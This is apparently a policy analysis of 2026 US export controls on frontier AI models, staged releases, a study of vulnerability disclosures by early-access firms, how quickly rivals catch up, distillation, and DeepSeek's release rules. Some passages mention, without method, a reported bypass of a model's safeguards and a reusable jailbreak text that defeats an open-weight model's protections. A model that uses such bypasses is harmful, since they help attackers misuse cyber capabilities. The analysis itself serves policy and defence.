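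The letter also relied on the deemed export rule. If an engineer in Boston gives controlled technology to a French colleague in the same office, US law can treat this as an export to France. The rule does not apply if the colleague is a lawful permanent resident of the United States.

Both ideas were well established, but Commerce had not applied them to the mere use of an AI model. Users of Fable 5 had only hosted access, so they never received its weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the bureau treated remote use of software as outside its controls, provided no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the bureau already had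 that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the arguments for and against treating access to a model as a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that potential access is not enough. Commerce could reply that users can recover some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. But the regulations exclude finished programs from deemed exports even though people can reverse-engineer them into something like source code, so it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count as a release.

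Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested an alternative, that an individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop some other controlled item. This avoids the dispute about release, since the user plainly receives the answer. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and identified no such items.

The letter was also oddly broad. Lutnick cited a provision on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but required a licence for foreigners everywhere. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks public evidence of the models' offensive abilities gave the bureau a factual basis for its concern, but it found no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person.

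Two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick for his evidence and criteria. They also asked whether the department had carried out the interagency consultation and public notice that the export-control law requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

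Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later but reserved the right to reimpose them. The legal objections seem strong where a foreigner only uses a hosted model. They would be much weaker if Anthropic had sent the weights abroad, because the weights are the technology itself.

### GPT-5.6 and the power of a request

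On 26 June, the day Commerce partly restored access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to an initial group of about 20 partners. The government had requested this limited start but had not ordered it. OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do and told it which organisations were taking part.

OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step towards wider availability while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". The restriction was brief, since GPT-5.6 Sol was the company's general model by August.

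The White House denied July press reports that it was choosing who received access. OpenAI's statement doesn't show whether they were right. A company that tells officials whom it has chosen still makes the decision, unless the officials can object to a name, which in practice gives them a veto. The June order provides for a middle arrangement in which the developer and the government select partners together.

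A formally voluntary request may also be hard to refuse. OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take a competitor's models offline with about 90 minutes' notice. It may have agreed out of fear, but it also had its own reasons for caution about cyber capabilities. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company agreed willingly, and an informal request produces no licence decision that anyone could challenge in court.

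### Security and arbitrary power

Lutnick acted because officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose, but the worry is reasonable for a model that can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

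The government also had reason to move quickly. A working bypass for a public model can spread to many users at once. If officials were unsure how serious Amazon's discovery was, stopping access let them investigate before deciding what to do. Anthropic thought that perfect protection was probably impossible and that someone would eventually find a way around most of Fable's safeguards.

The government could not leave the decision to Anthropic, because the company had a conflict of interest. Officials may also know from intelligence that a foreign service is trying to obtain a model but be unable to tell the developer how they know. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. It objected to the procedure, and wanted one that was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

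That complaint is persuasive. The reported bypass concerned Fable's safeguards, but the letter also cut off access to Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had fewer safeguards to get past. Those users lost a defensive tool for at least two weeks. Officials may have worried about foreign nationals inside the vetted organisations, or about something they could not disclose, but temporarily restricting only Fable would have addressed the risk shown by the public evidence and harmed defenders much less.

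Civil libertarians are more concerned about who might use such a power, and against whom. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that letting officials help choose early users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in conflict with it. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. The dispute shows why a company in Anthropic's position would want published criteria and a right of appeal, but it doesn't show that the June letter was retaliation, especially since the warning came from Amazon's research.

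Another objection concerns freedom of information. US export rules exempt software that has already spread widely, and US sanctions law protects the exchange of "informational materials". Harvard Law Review traces both exceptions to the First Amendment's protection of access to information, and Legion's lawsuit uses the second. A licence requirement for the whole model restricts every answer it gives, though a court might decide that this protection covers an answer explaining a poem but not one containing a working exploit.

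Published criteria and a quick independent review would address many of these objections and still let the government act in an emergency. Officials could immediately impose a short suspension but would then have to show their evidence to a judge or another cleared reviewer, in secret if necessary. The developer could respond to the evidence, and the suspension would lapse unless the reviewer extended it. The procedure would still depend on classified evidence that most affected users could never see.

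### Allies in the same position as rivals

Unlike the June letter, the diffusion rule distinguished allies from rivals. The partial reopening on 26 June helped US organisations first. Four days later, after the controls had ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners in Project Glasswing, both American and foreign.

Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. In practice, Anthropic's shutdown hit American users just as hard. But Americans can vote for the government that issued the order and can more easily challenge it in court. A European ministry has to rely on diplomacy, or on a contract with a company that must obey US law even when that conflicts with the contract.

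Allied institutions got access in other ways. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. NATO and ENISA also had access through OpenAI and, reportedly, Glasswing. Reports that ENISA lost its invitation from Anthropic are unconfirmed.

These arrangements help the agencies involved, but they don't give an ally's banks, hospitals and software companies reliable access to the same tools. An institute that tests a model before its release may learn that it is dangerous months before the organisations it wants to protect can use the model to repair software.

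In November, Representative Lori Trahan called for allies to have priority access. Such a rule could use a list of allies like the diffusion rule's, but apply it to hosted use instead of copies of weights. If Commerce again restricted a model, users in listed countries could keep their access under conditions agreed in advance. A list based on where an organisation is established would be easier to apply than one based on each user's nationality.

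An advance commitment to listed countries would bring back the diffusion rule's main difficulty, because every list leaves countries out. It could also leave allies exposed if the danger was a flaw in the model's safeguards, since an attacker might work through an account in a listed country. The commitment would therefore probably need an exception for emergencies, and allies would want to know who could invoke it and for how long.

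### An exclusive window for the Pentagon

A proposal published three days after the June order would make allies wait longer for access. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026), Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that the US military should have the most important new models to itself before their public release. Elbaum worries that rivals can distil a model soon after it becomes public, so the Pentagon loses its advantage before it has built the model into its own systems.

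Under his plan, Pentagon staff would work inside AI companies and follow models months before release. If they saw a major advance, the Pentagon would negotiate a period of exclusive use. The National Security Council could designate the model as important for "strategic overmatch", which would give legal cover for the delay. The government would pay the developer an "overmatch premium" to compensate for lost sales.

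The June order gives the government up to 30 days to examine a model before trusted partners get it. Elbaum instead wants the military to acquire and integrate a model months before its public launch if it has strategic value, even if it poses no particular danger to the public.

Elbaum argues that a few months of exclusive use would help the United States even if a rival could send a model hundreds of thousands of queries within days of its release. Because new models appear every four to six months, he reasons, the United States would, with enough warning and that period of exclusive use, be launching the next model by the time a rival had finished copying the last one. That depends on the Pentagon's speed as well as the rival's, and Elbaum acknowledges that the Pentagon's testing can't keep up with the current pace of AI updates. If the period is short, it might end before the military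 is ready, or the military might be tempted to deploy a model it hasn't tested properly.

Exclusive use of a model that finds software flaws would also create a conflict that the proposal doesn't address. The military could report a flaw so the software's maker could fix it, or keep it secret to use against an adversary. The premium would compensate the developer for waiting, but not the hospitals and allied governments that run the same software. They would remain exposed throughout the exclusive period, without knowing which flaws the Pentagon had already found.

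## Did early access help the defenders who had it?

Early access probably helped defenders find and repair more flaws. In the six months after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, the project's main partners disclosed far more flaws in their own software than firms without access did, and there is no sign that repairs slowed. It is still unknown whether attackers broke into fewer systems as a result.

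The most detailed evidence comes from a single-author preprint by Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, dated November 2026. It has not been peer reviewed. When a software maker or researcher discloses a flaw, the flaw normally gets an identifier in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, with the date and the affected product. Mosk combined about 177,000 CVE records from January 2024 to October 2026 with lists of the flaws that attackers are known to have used.

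### Comparing firms with and without access

Comparing disclosures before and after the launch would not isolate the effect of access, because AI tools were improving for everyone. Mosk therefore uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. If monthly disclosures rise from 10 to 30 at firms with access and from 4 to 8 at firms without it, they triple in the first group and double in the second, so the estimated effect of access is a factor of 1.5. Permanent differences between the groups, such as size, don't affect the estimate, because each group is compared with its own past. But the estimate is right only if disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups without the programme.

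The firms with access are the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May 2026. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TP-Link. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of these firms could join. Russian firms were barred too, but few of them use the CVE system. Adding nine Russian firms to the comparison group added only 10 flaws and did not change the result.

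Chinese firms had their own, weaker AI tools. On a US government test of exploit writing, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2, one of the most capable Chinese models, scored 21.4. Anthropic's best public model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 38.1. The Chinese firms could not use it either, so some of the apparent benefit of Mythos Preview in this comparison may have come from access to public American models.

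A second comparison partly deals with this by using 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, which could buy the public American models. It ends in May 2026 because Anthropic did not name the organisations it added to Glasswing in June, and some of the 26 may have been among them.

### More flaws disclosed, no slower repair

| Measure for the firms with access | Before access | Estimated effect of access | Compared with |
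|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed, per firm per month | 29 | About 36 more (+120%) | Chinese firms |
| High-impact flaws disclosed, per firm per month | 14.5 | About 23 more (+150%) | Chinese firms |
| Share exploited within a month of disclosure | 1.4% | Down 0.9 percentage points | Chinese firms |
| Share exploited within three months | 1.9% | Down 1.2 percentage points | 26 large non-Chinese firms |
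| Number exploited within three months, all 13 firms | About 6.5 a month | No significant change | 26 large non-Chinese firms |
| Time vendors took to repair reported flaws | 28% repaired within 90 days | No significant change | Other non-Chinese vendors |

Disclosures rose most for high-impact flaws, those that could do more damage than the median flaw. They roughly doubled for flaws that an attacker can use over a network without an account, and for subtle flaws, such as a missing permission check, that no automatic test can confirm. The increase therefore went beyond memory errors, which AI models find most easily because a crash proves the mistake.

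The actual average for the 13 firms rose from 29 disclosures a month to 116, much more than the estimated effect of 36. Part of the rise would have happened anyway, judging by the Chinese firms. The estimate also weights each firm's percentage growth equally, whereas Microsoft and Google dominate the average. Between June and September, Microsoft disclosed almost 600 flaws a month and Google about 670.

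Finding more flaws could have overwhelmed the people who repair them. Mosk tested this on 658 flaws reported to vendors by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers. Vendors with access became, if anything, slightly faster at repairing them, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass repairs on to users.

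However, both measures cover only disclosed flaws, and the Zero Day Initiative normally publishes a flaw once a repair is ready. Flaws still waiting in a vendor's queue wouldn't appear, and the queue may be where the delay is. Repairs also protect only those who install them, and the study has no data on installation.

### Attackers did not use the extra flaws

Disclosing a flaw also alerts attackers, who can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. If the extra disclosures had helped attackers much, the number of exploited flaws should have risen.

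The number of flaws that attackers exploited stayed about the same while the total number disclosed grew, so the share exploited fell by about two-thirds. If attackers use 2 of 100 disclosed flaws one month and 2 of 200 the next, the share halves but users are no safer from those two. The fall in the share is therefore weak evidence of protection, though it suggests that attackers weren't using most of the added flaws.

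Mosk considers whether the firms found flaws before attackers could. If they did, there should eventually be fewer zero-days, which are flaws that attackers are already using when they become public. The 13 firms still had about four a month. Any benefit might take longer to appear, since attackers had probably prepared most of the summer's zero-days before April.

The numbers are so small that the comparison could miss even a fairly large effect. Within three months of disclosure, attackers exploited 59 flaws in the 13 firms' products and only eight in the Chinese firms' products. Analysts also detect attacks on Chinese products a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for the 13 firms. Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share suggestive but not established.

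Relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms, the number of flaws with working public exploit code rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers had more ready-made tools but did not use noticeably more of them within three months. They may have limited time and pick only the most rewarding flaws, in which case they could exploit more if attacks took less effort.

### What happened to outside researchers and excluded firms

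Large software companies run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for valid reports of flaws. These researchers had no access to Mythos Preview but now competed with company teams that did. Mosk followed 7,237 of them, each credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024.

After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it, relative to researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese firms' code and were just as likely to remain active. They seem to have moved to software where they faced less competition.

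This gives firms without access a little extra help. The shift means that each of the 981 researchers who had mainly studied the 13 firms' code reports about one fewer flaw there every two years. By the same calculation, researchers find roughly 30 more flaws a month for all other non-Chinese vendors combined, compared with about 470 more a month that the 13 firms gained from access. Part of the shift may have begun before the launch, since these researchers' reports on the 13 firms were already gradually declining during 2025.

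Total external reports about the 13 firms' products tripled, from about 18 per firm per month to 54, mostly from people who had no credited reports in 2024. Independent newcomers had no access to Mythos Preview, so something else must explain much of their activity, perhaps better public AI models or the publicity around Glasswing. Finds by the firms' own teams rose from about 4 a month to 32. This increase is the clearest sign that access mattered, but it accounts for only about a third of the rise in disclosures.

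Chinese disclosures also rose, from 157 a month to 193, and outside researchers reported more flaws in Chinese products than before. But the firms with access pulled well ahead, so the harm to the excluded firms is relative. The gap is more between products than between countries. A Chinese bank that runs Windows can install Microsoft's repairs, while a household in an allied country with a Chinese router depends on a manufacturer that could not use the model.

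### Which doubts the study answers

Anthropic chose firms whose software mattered most, and those firms also have large security teams. They might have pulled ahead in 2026 even without early access. Mosk tests this explanation and several others.

| Possible problem | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The 13 firms were already pulling ahead | Allow them their own trend; pretend the launch came a year earlier | Still about +100%; the pretended launch shows no effect |
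| One giant produces the result | Leave out each firm in turn | From +100% (without Google) to +140% (without the Linux Foundation) |
| Thirteen firms are too few for ordinary statistics | Recalculate the uncertainty in twelve ways | Eleven of the twelve ranges exclude zero |
| Small Chinese vendors are a poor match | Keep only 27 well-known Chinese technology firms | About +90% |
| The firms were clearing a backlog | Measure the wait between registering a flaw and publishing it | Median wait fell from 75 days to 22; long-delayed disclosures did not rise |
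| Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, caused the rise | Estimate its effect separately | About +60% remains for Mythos Preview |

These checks make a coincidence unlikely and deal well with the worry about a single dominant firm. The backlog check is a little weaker, because a vendor may register a flaw only when a fix is ready.

Chinese disclosure rules are a more serious concern. Since 2021, vendors in China have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and nobody may share the details with foreign organisations other than the vendor. The rules themselves don't invalidate the comparison, but tightening them after April would have made the Glasswing firms look better. Mosk finds no sign of such tightening. After the launch, Chinese vendors registered more of their own flaws, up from 46 a month to 62, and the share published by independent bodies barely changed. But any flaws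 that the authorities kept out of every database would not appear in public data.

The Opus 4.6 check matters most because it roughly halves the estimated effect. That reduction may be too large, since some partners were already using Mythos Preview in March and the check attributes that month's rise to Opus. It may also be too small, because the check doesn't account for the public American models released after April, which Chinese firms couldn't use either.

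The comparison with large non-Chinese firms addresses that problem, but it covers only the first two months. It shows a rise of only about 40 per cent, which is borderline statistically significant. The comparison with Chinese firms roughly agrees, showing rises of about 27 and 68 per cent in those two months. The larger effect came in the summer, when only the Chinese comparison is available and Anthropic had released a newer Mythos model. An effect of around 40 per cent in the first two months therefore seems better supported than a doubling over six months.

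The second comparison also counts Cloudflare among the 26 firms without early access, but in its May update, Anthropic described Cloudflare's results as those of a Glasswing partner. Other firms in the comparison group may have been among the unnamed organisations that got access at the launch. If so, the 40 per cent figure is probably too low.

Cloudflare's case also shows how many bugs the public record can omit. The company told Anthropic it had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, but Mosk's data show no published flaws for it in April or May and only about one a month over the summer. JPMorganChase, a launch partner, published none in nearly three years. Much of what a bank or an online service repairs is private code that never gets a CVE number, so the study provides little evidence on whether early access helped the kind of user that allied governments most want to protect.

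### Other counts

Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted the serious flaws published by 21 major software and hardware organisations. The total was about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before the Mythos announcement. The count uses a simpler method and confirms a very large rise, but it can't separate the effect of early access from other changes, because it has no comparison group and mixes firms that had early access with firms that may not have.

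The rise also spread well beyond the first users. According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), organisations of all kinds published about 8,500 serious flaws in October 2026, five times as many as a year earlier. In July, the 21 major organisations accounted for less than half of the total. Either other defenders were using widely available tools to catch up, or many more people had started looking for flaws.

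The effect of a better model is hard to separate from the effect of more effort. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that Glasswing's usage credits probably led to a surge in spending, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. It concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws may be mainly fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Mosk's estimate has the same limitation, because the firms it covers received a better model, free use of it and a strong reason to hurry all at once.

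Anthropic's own figures are larger. After about a month, it reported that it and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. These figures cover discoveries not yet on the public record, which neither Mosk nor Epoch AI can count. But they come from the model's developer and its partners, with no estimate of what they would have found otherwise, and outsiders can't yet inspect the details. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected to being asked to take the company's word and was puzzled that almost none of the flaws had been patched.

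Anthropic's open-source work is easier to check. It uses Claude models to scan projects that often depend on volunteers, then sends the findings to outside security firms for review or directly to the maintainers. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
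| Reported to maintainers, including unreviewed findings | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

About 94 per cent of the reviewed findings were real, but maintainers had repaired only about one in eight of those they received. In May, Anthropic said some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. It now publishes a digital fingerprint of many findings so that outsiders can later verify that it hasn't altered them. This partly answers Schneier, but Anthropic has not yet published fingerprints for most of the 37,966 findings.

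VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. The security firm traced only 442 published CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, and knew of attacks on just two of them. It found 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's public list and only 217 findings marked as fixed, far fewer than the 629 on the company's dashboard. These figures don't contradict Mosk, because they cover flaws credited to Anthropic, and partners publish most of their finds under their own names. A low number of attacks is also the result one would hope for if defenders are finding flaws first.

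The criticism is stronger when it concerns the burden on maintainers. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities. Curl is an unusually hard test because other AI tools had already searched its code thoroughly, but its volunteers still had to read every report. The large firms in Mosk's study have staff to do that work. A volunteer project may gain more from ready-made patches and money for reviewers than from earlier access to a model that finds flaws faster than anyone can repair them.

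## How long does a head start last when software can be copied?

The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones suggests that a head start in software security lasts about four to seven months. A large software company can repair many flaws in that time, but a hospital's supplier or a volunteer project may still be writing patches when attackers get an equally capable model.

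That estimate assumes that attackers wait for someone to publish a comparable model. They could instead steal the original in its first week or borrow a customer's account on the first day.

### Five routes around a restriction

| Route | What the excluded user gets | Can anyone undo it? | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The complete model | No | The developer's security before the theft |
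| Published weights | A complete model, often another developer's equivalent | No | The publisher's own decision, or a law on releasing weights |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities, in a new model | The provider can stop further copying but can't reach the new model | Account checks, monitoring and safeguards |
| Borrowed or resold access | Use of the model, without a copy | Yes for future use, no for results | Identity checks and monitoring |
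| Independent development | A model of the user's own | No | Export controls on chips |

Theft does the most damage to a staged release. The thief gets everything the first users have, can strip out the safeguards and can use the model without sending requests to the developer. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers commit to protecting the weights of more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves. Outsiders can't tell from such a commitment whether a company could keep out a foreign intelligence service. In the earlier worked example, a leak that was certain to happen erased a pilot's entire advantage.

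Published weights reach many more people, including amateurs who could neither steal nor train a model. The publisher is often a competitor that has caught up, as with the GPT-2 replica. After publication, nobody can repair the safeguards in the copies. *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the research group FAR.AI, warns that attackers can keep using the same piece of text indefinitely to get past the safeguards on many different requests. A company providing hosted access to a model could block that text once it found out.

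Distillation trains a new model on an existing model's answers. It copies only what appears in those answers, so the new model usually gains some abilities and misses others. Distillation also takes far less computing power than developing those abilities from scratch, which makes chip controls a weaker obstacle.

Buying resold access takes no technical skill. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies since September 2025, but services were openly reselling access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price, according to May 2026 research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, described in TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. China's own Ministry of State Security warned people that such services might encrypt data poorly, supply a different model from the one advertised or keep users' data. When a provider closes a reseller's account, all the reseller's customers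 lose access at once, though they can look for another reseller.

A rival that develops its own model copies nothing, so the supplier has nothing to withdraw. *Red Lines* (2026), a paper on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that make highly capable models and release their weights. American chip controls can slow such firms, but Chinese chips are now good enough for some of the work. DeepSeek serves its V4.1 Flash model to large numbers of users on Huawei chips, according to the Singaporean news report *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* (联合早报). Each chip earns only about 37 per cent as much per hour as an unnamed competitor's. These figures are for running a finished model, so they don't show that DeepSeek could train a frontier model on the same chips.

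### What a provider can take back

Chicago Policy Review points out that a fighter aircraft is largely fixed once delivered, whereas the provider of a hosted model can keep changing what the model does and who may use it. A developer that hands over the weights loses that control.

Even with hosted access, users keep what they learned or built after their access ends. Suppose a foreign ministry uses a hosted model to find 40 unrepaired software flaws and loses access the next day. It still has the list of flaws, any exploits it wrote and any model it trained on the hosted model's answers, and its staff know where similar flaws tend to occur.

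Some of this knowledge expires, because a software flaw is of little use to an attacker once everyone has installed the fix. A provider that kept logs could therefore look up which flaws the ministry found and warn the software's makers, which would partly reverse the harm. The provider couldn't do this if it had agreed not to keep the customer's records, or if the ministry ran the model from its own copy of the weights. A distilled model stays useful longer than a list of flaws, although newer models will eventually overtake it.

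### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimates that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that gap was six to ten months.

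The open models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The article reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a more recent model, did better than GLM-5.2. Moonshot released it as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on joint testing by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still puts K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models. One test used 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and measured how far a model got towards a working exploit. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide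 margin*, the leading American models averaged about 76 per cent, while K3 could not manage the hardest stages. K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its first partners on 7 April. If the four-to-seven-month lag held, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between early August and early November. K3's weaker results in July are consistent with that timing but don't confirm it. The lag estimate is based on older closed models, and a model that is unusually far ahead may take longer to match.

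The cyber estimate is also not a reliable guide to other dangers. A model that lags by five months in exploiting software could lag by much more or less in biology, because the two fields need different training data and different tests.

For a rival state, the lag may be shorter than either estimate. A Chinese developer may have used a model privately for months before publishing its weights, and its government may have had access too. The lag until weights are published is a better guide to when criminals and amateurs can catch up.

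### An invented timetable

A head start is long enough if defenders can find and repair the flaws a model reveals, and install the fixes, before attackers get an equivalent model. The table shows this calculation for three imaginary suppliers, using invented working times throughout and counting four months as 17 weeks and seven months as 30.

| Weeks | Browser maker | Supplier of hospital software | Maker of power-grid equipment |
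|---|---|---|---|
| Find and confirm a flaw | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Write and test the repair | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Get most customers to install it | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | **7** | **21** | **38** |
| Time left from a four-month lag | 10 | −4 | −21 |
| Time left from a seven-month lag | 23 | 9 | −8 |

The browser maker finishes comfortably whether the lag is four months or seven, because its product updates itself. The hospital supplier is four weeks late with a four-month lag but has nine weeks to spare with a seven-month one. The grid manufacturer is late in both cases. Even if its engineers found and repaired the flaw instantly, installation alone would take more than four months.

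These totals are for a single flaw. Suppose the hospital supplier finds 100 flaws at once and can start work on ten a week. The last batch then starts nine weeks after the first, which uses up all the spare time from the seven-month lag. The backlog of flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers suggests such queues are a real problem.

Theft shortens the timetable for everyone. If someone stole the weights in week 8, only the browser maker would have finished. The hospital supplier would still be writing its patch, and the thief could use the model to search for the same flaw.

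Finishing on time doesn't remove all the danger either. The hospital supplier publishes its repair in week 11, but its customers need until week 21 to install it. During those ten weeks, attackers can work backwards from the repair to find the flaw, even with an older model. Automatic updates or staff sent to help hospitals install the repair would shorten this period, but a longer head start wouldn't.

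The first users may also stay ahead by moving to a newer model by the time attackers match the old one. This helps a supplier that has already fixed the flaws the old model could find. For the grid manufacturer, a newer model mostly adds to a list of flaws it hasn't yet dealt with.

### Did Chinese developers copy American models?

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers have shortened the lag by distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. The evidence that Chinese developers collected these answers on a large scale is stronger than the evidence about how much this helped.

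According to Elbaum, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers of sending its Claude models millions of requests through thousands of fraudulent accounts. A provider is well placed to observe this because it records the number and content of requests. But it can't tell from those records which answers a developer used in training, or how good the developer's model would have been without them.

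The US government has made similar claims. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo that access to American models was an "unprotected pipeline" for intellectual property. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that the National Security Agency and other agencies warned in September of "industrial-scale" distillation, and that Kratsios claimed Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3.

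The dates make that claim hard to assess. Because of the June shutdown, ordinary users had Fable for less than three weeks in total before K3 appeared on 16 July. That might be long enough to collect Fable's answers for the last stages of training, but hardly long enough to train a large model from scratch. If Kratsios is right, Fable improved a model that Moonshot had already largely built, and a public release can help a competitor within weeks.

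The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak cyber results. One possible reason is that the public version of Fable blocked most cyber requests, so K3 would have learned little from its answers about exploiting software. If so, giving the public a restricted model and vetted users a less restricted one protects a dangerous skill from copying as well as from direct misuse.

Elbaum argues indirectly that distillation is very likely responsible for a significant part of China's progress, though he accepts that its exact contribution would be hard to measure. The United States controls about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 15 per cent, so he reasons that Chinese firms lacked the capacity for the trial and error needed to discover frontier capabilities alone. The argument would be weaker if Chinese researchers had found ways to train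 good models with less computing.

He also cites a 2023 Stanford project that produced a capable model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. But the project started from the trained Llama model, so the $600 paid only for the last step. A country with no strong base model could not catch up so cheaply.

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, only on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data, meaning text written by AI models. This is relevant but doesn't settle the dispute, because it covers only the base model and not the later training that teaches a model how to answer, where distillation is especially useful. Ordinary web pages may also contain text that other models wrote. The report gave DeepSeek no points for disclosing how it acquired its data.

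Supporters of staged release have good reason to check user accounts and watch for mass collection of model outputs, even if distillation explains only a small part of the lag. In that case, though, stopping distillation would not make the head start much longer.

### DeepSeek's rule for its strongest models

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that could keep its best models from being released for download. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each of these four risks, DeepSeek compares a new model with other developers' models and places it in one of three tiers.

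| Tier | The model's level | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without the hosted service's filters, and committee approval; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No publication unless the red-line analysis shows a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally |

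DeepSeek's red-line analysis compares the risk that remains after safeguards with the level the company considers unacceptable. If the remaining risk is too high, the company can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技.

DeepSeek assesses published weights separately from its website and hosted service. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that the company has less control over a model after publication and that the service's filters don't come with the weights. Before publishing any model, DeepSeek therefore tests it without those filters. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that for L2 models the company also prefers safeguards that still work after release. This preference is sensible because filters on DeepSeek's servers can't restrain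 someone running the model elsewhere.

The policy is strictest where publication would shorten head starts the most. If DeepSeek matched the frontier in cyber capability and published the weights, the lag would immediately fall to zero. Under L3, the company would normally keep such a model on its own servers. But a model's tier depends on what others have published. When someone publishes a stronger open-weight model, a slightly weaker one that would have been in L2 falls into L1, where it doesn't need the committee's approval, even though it is no safer than before.

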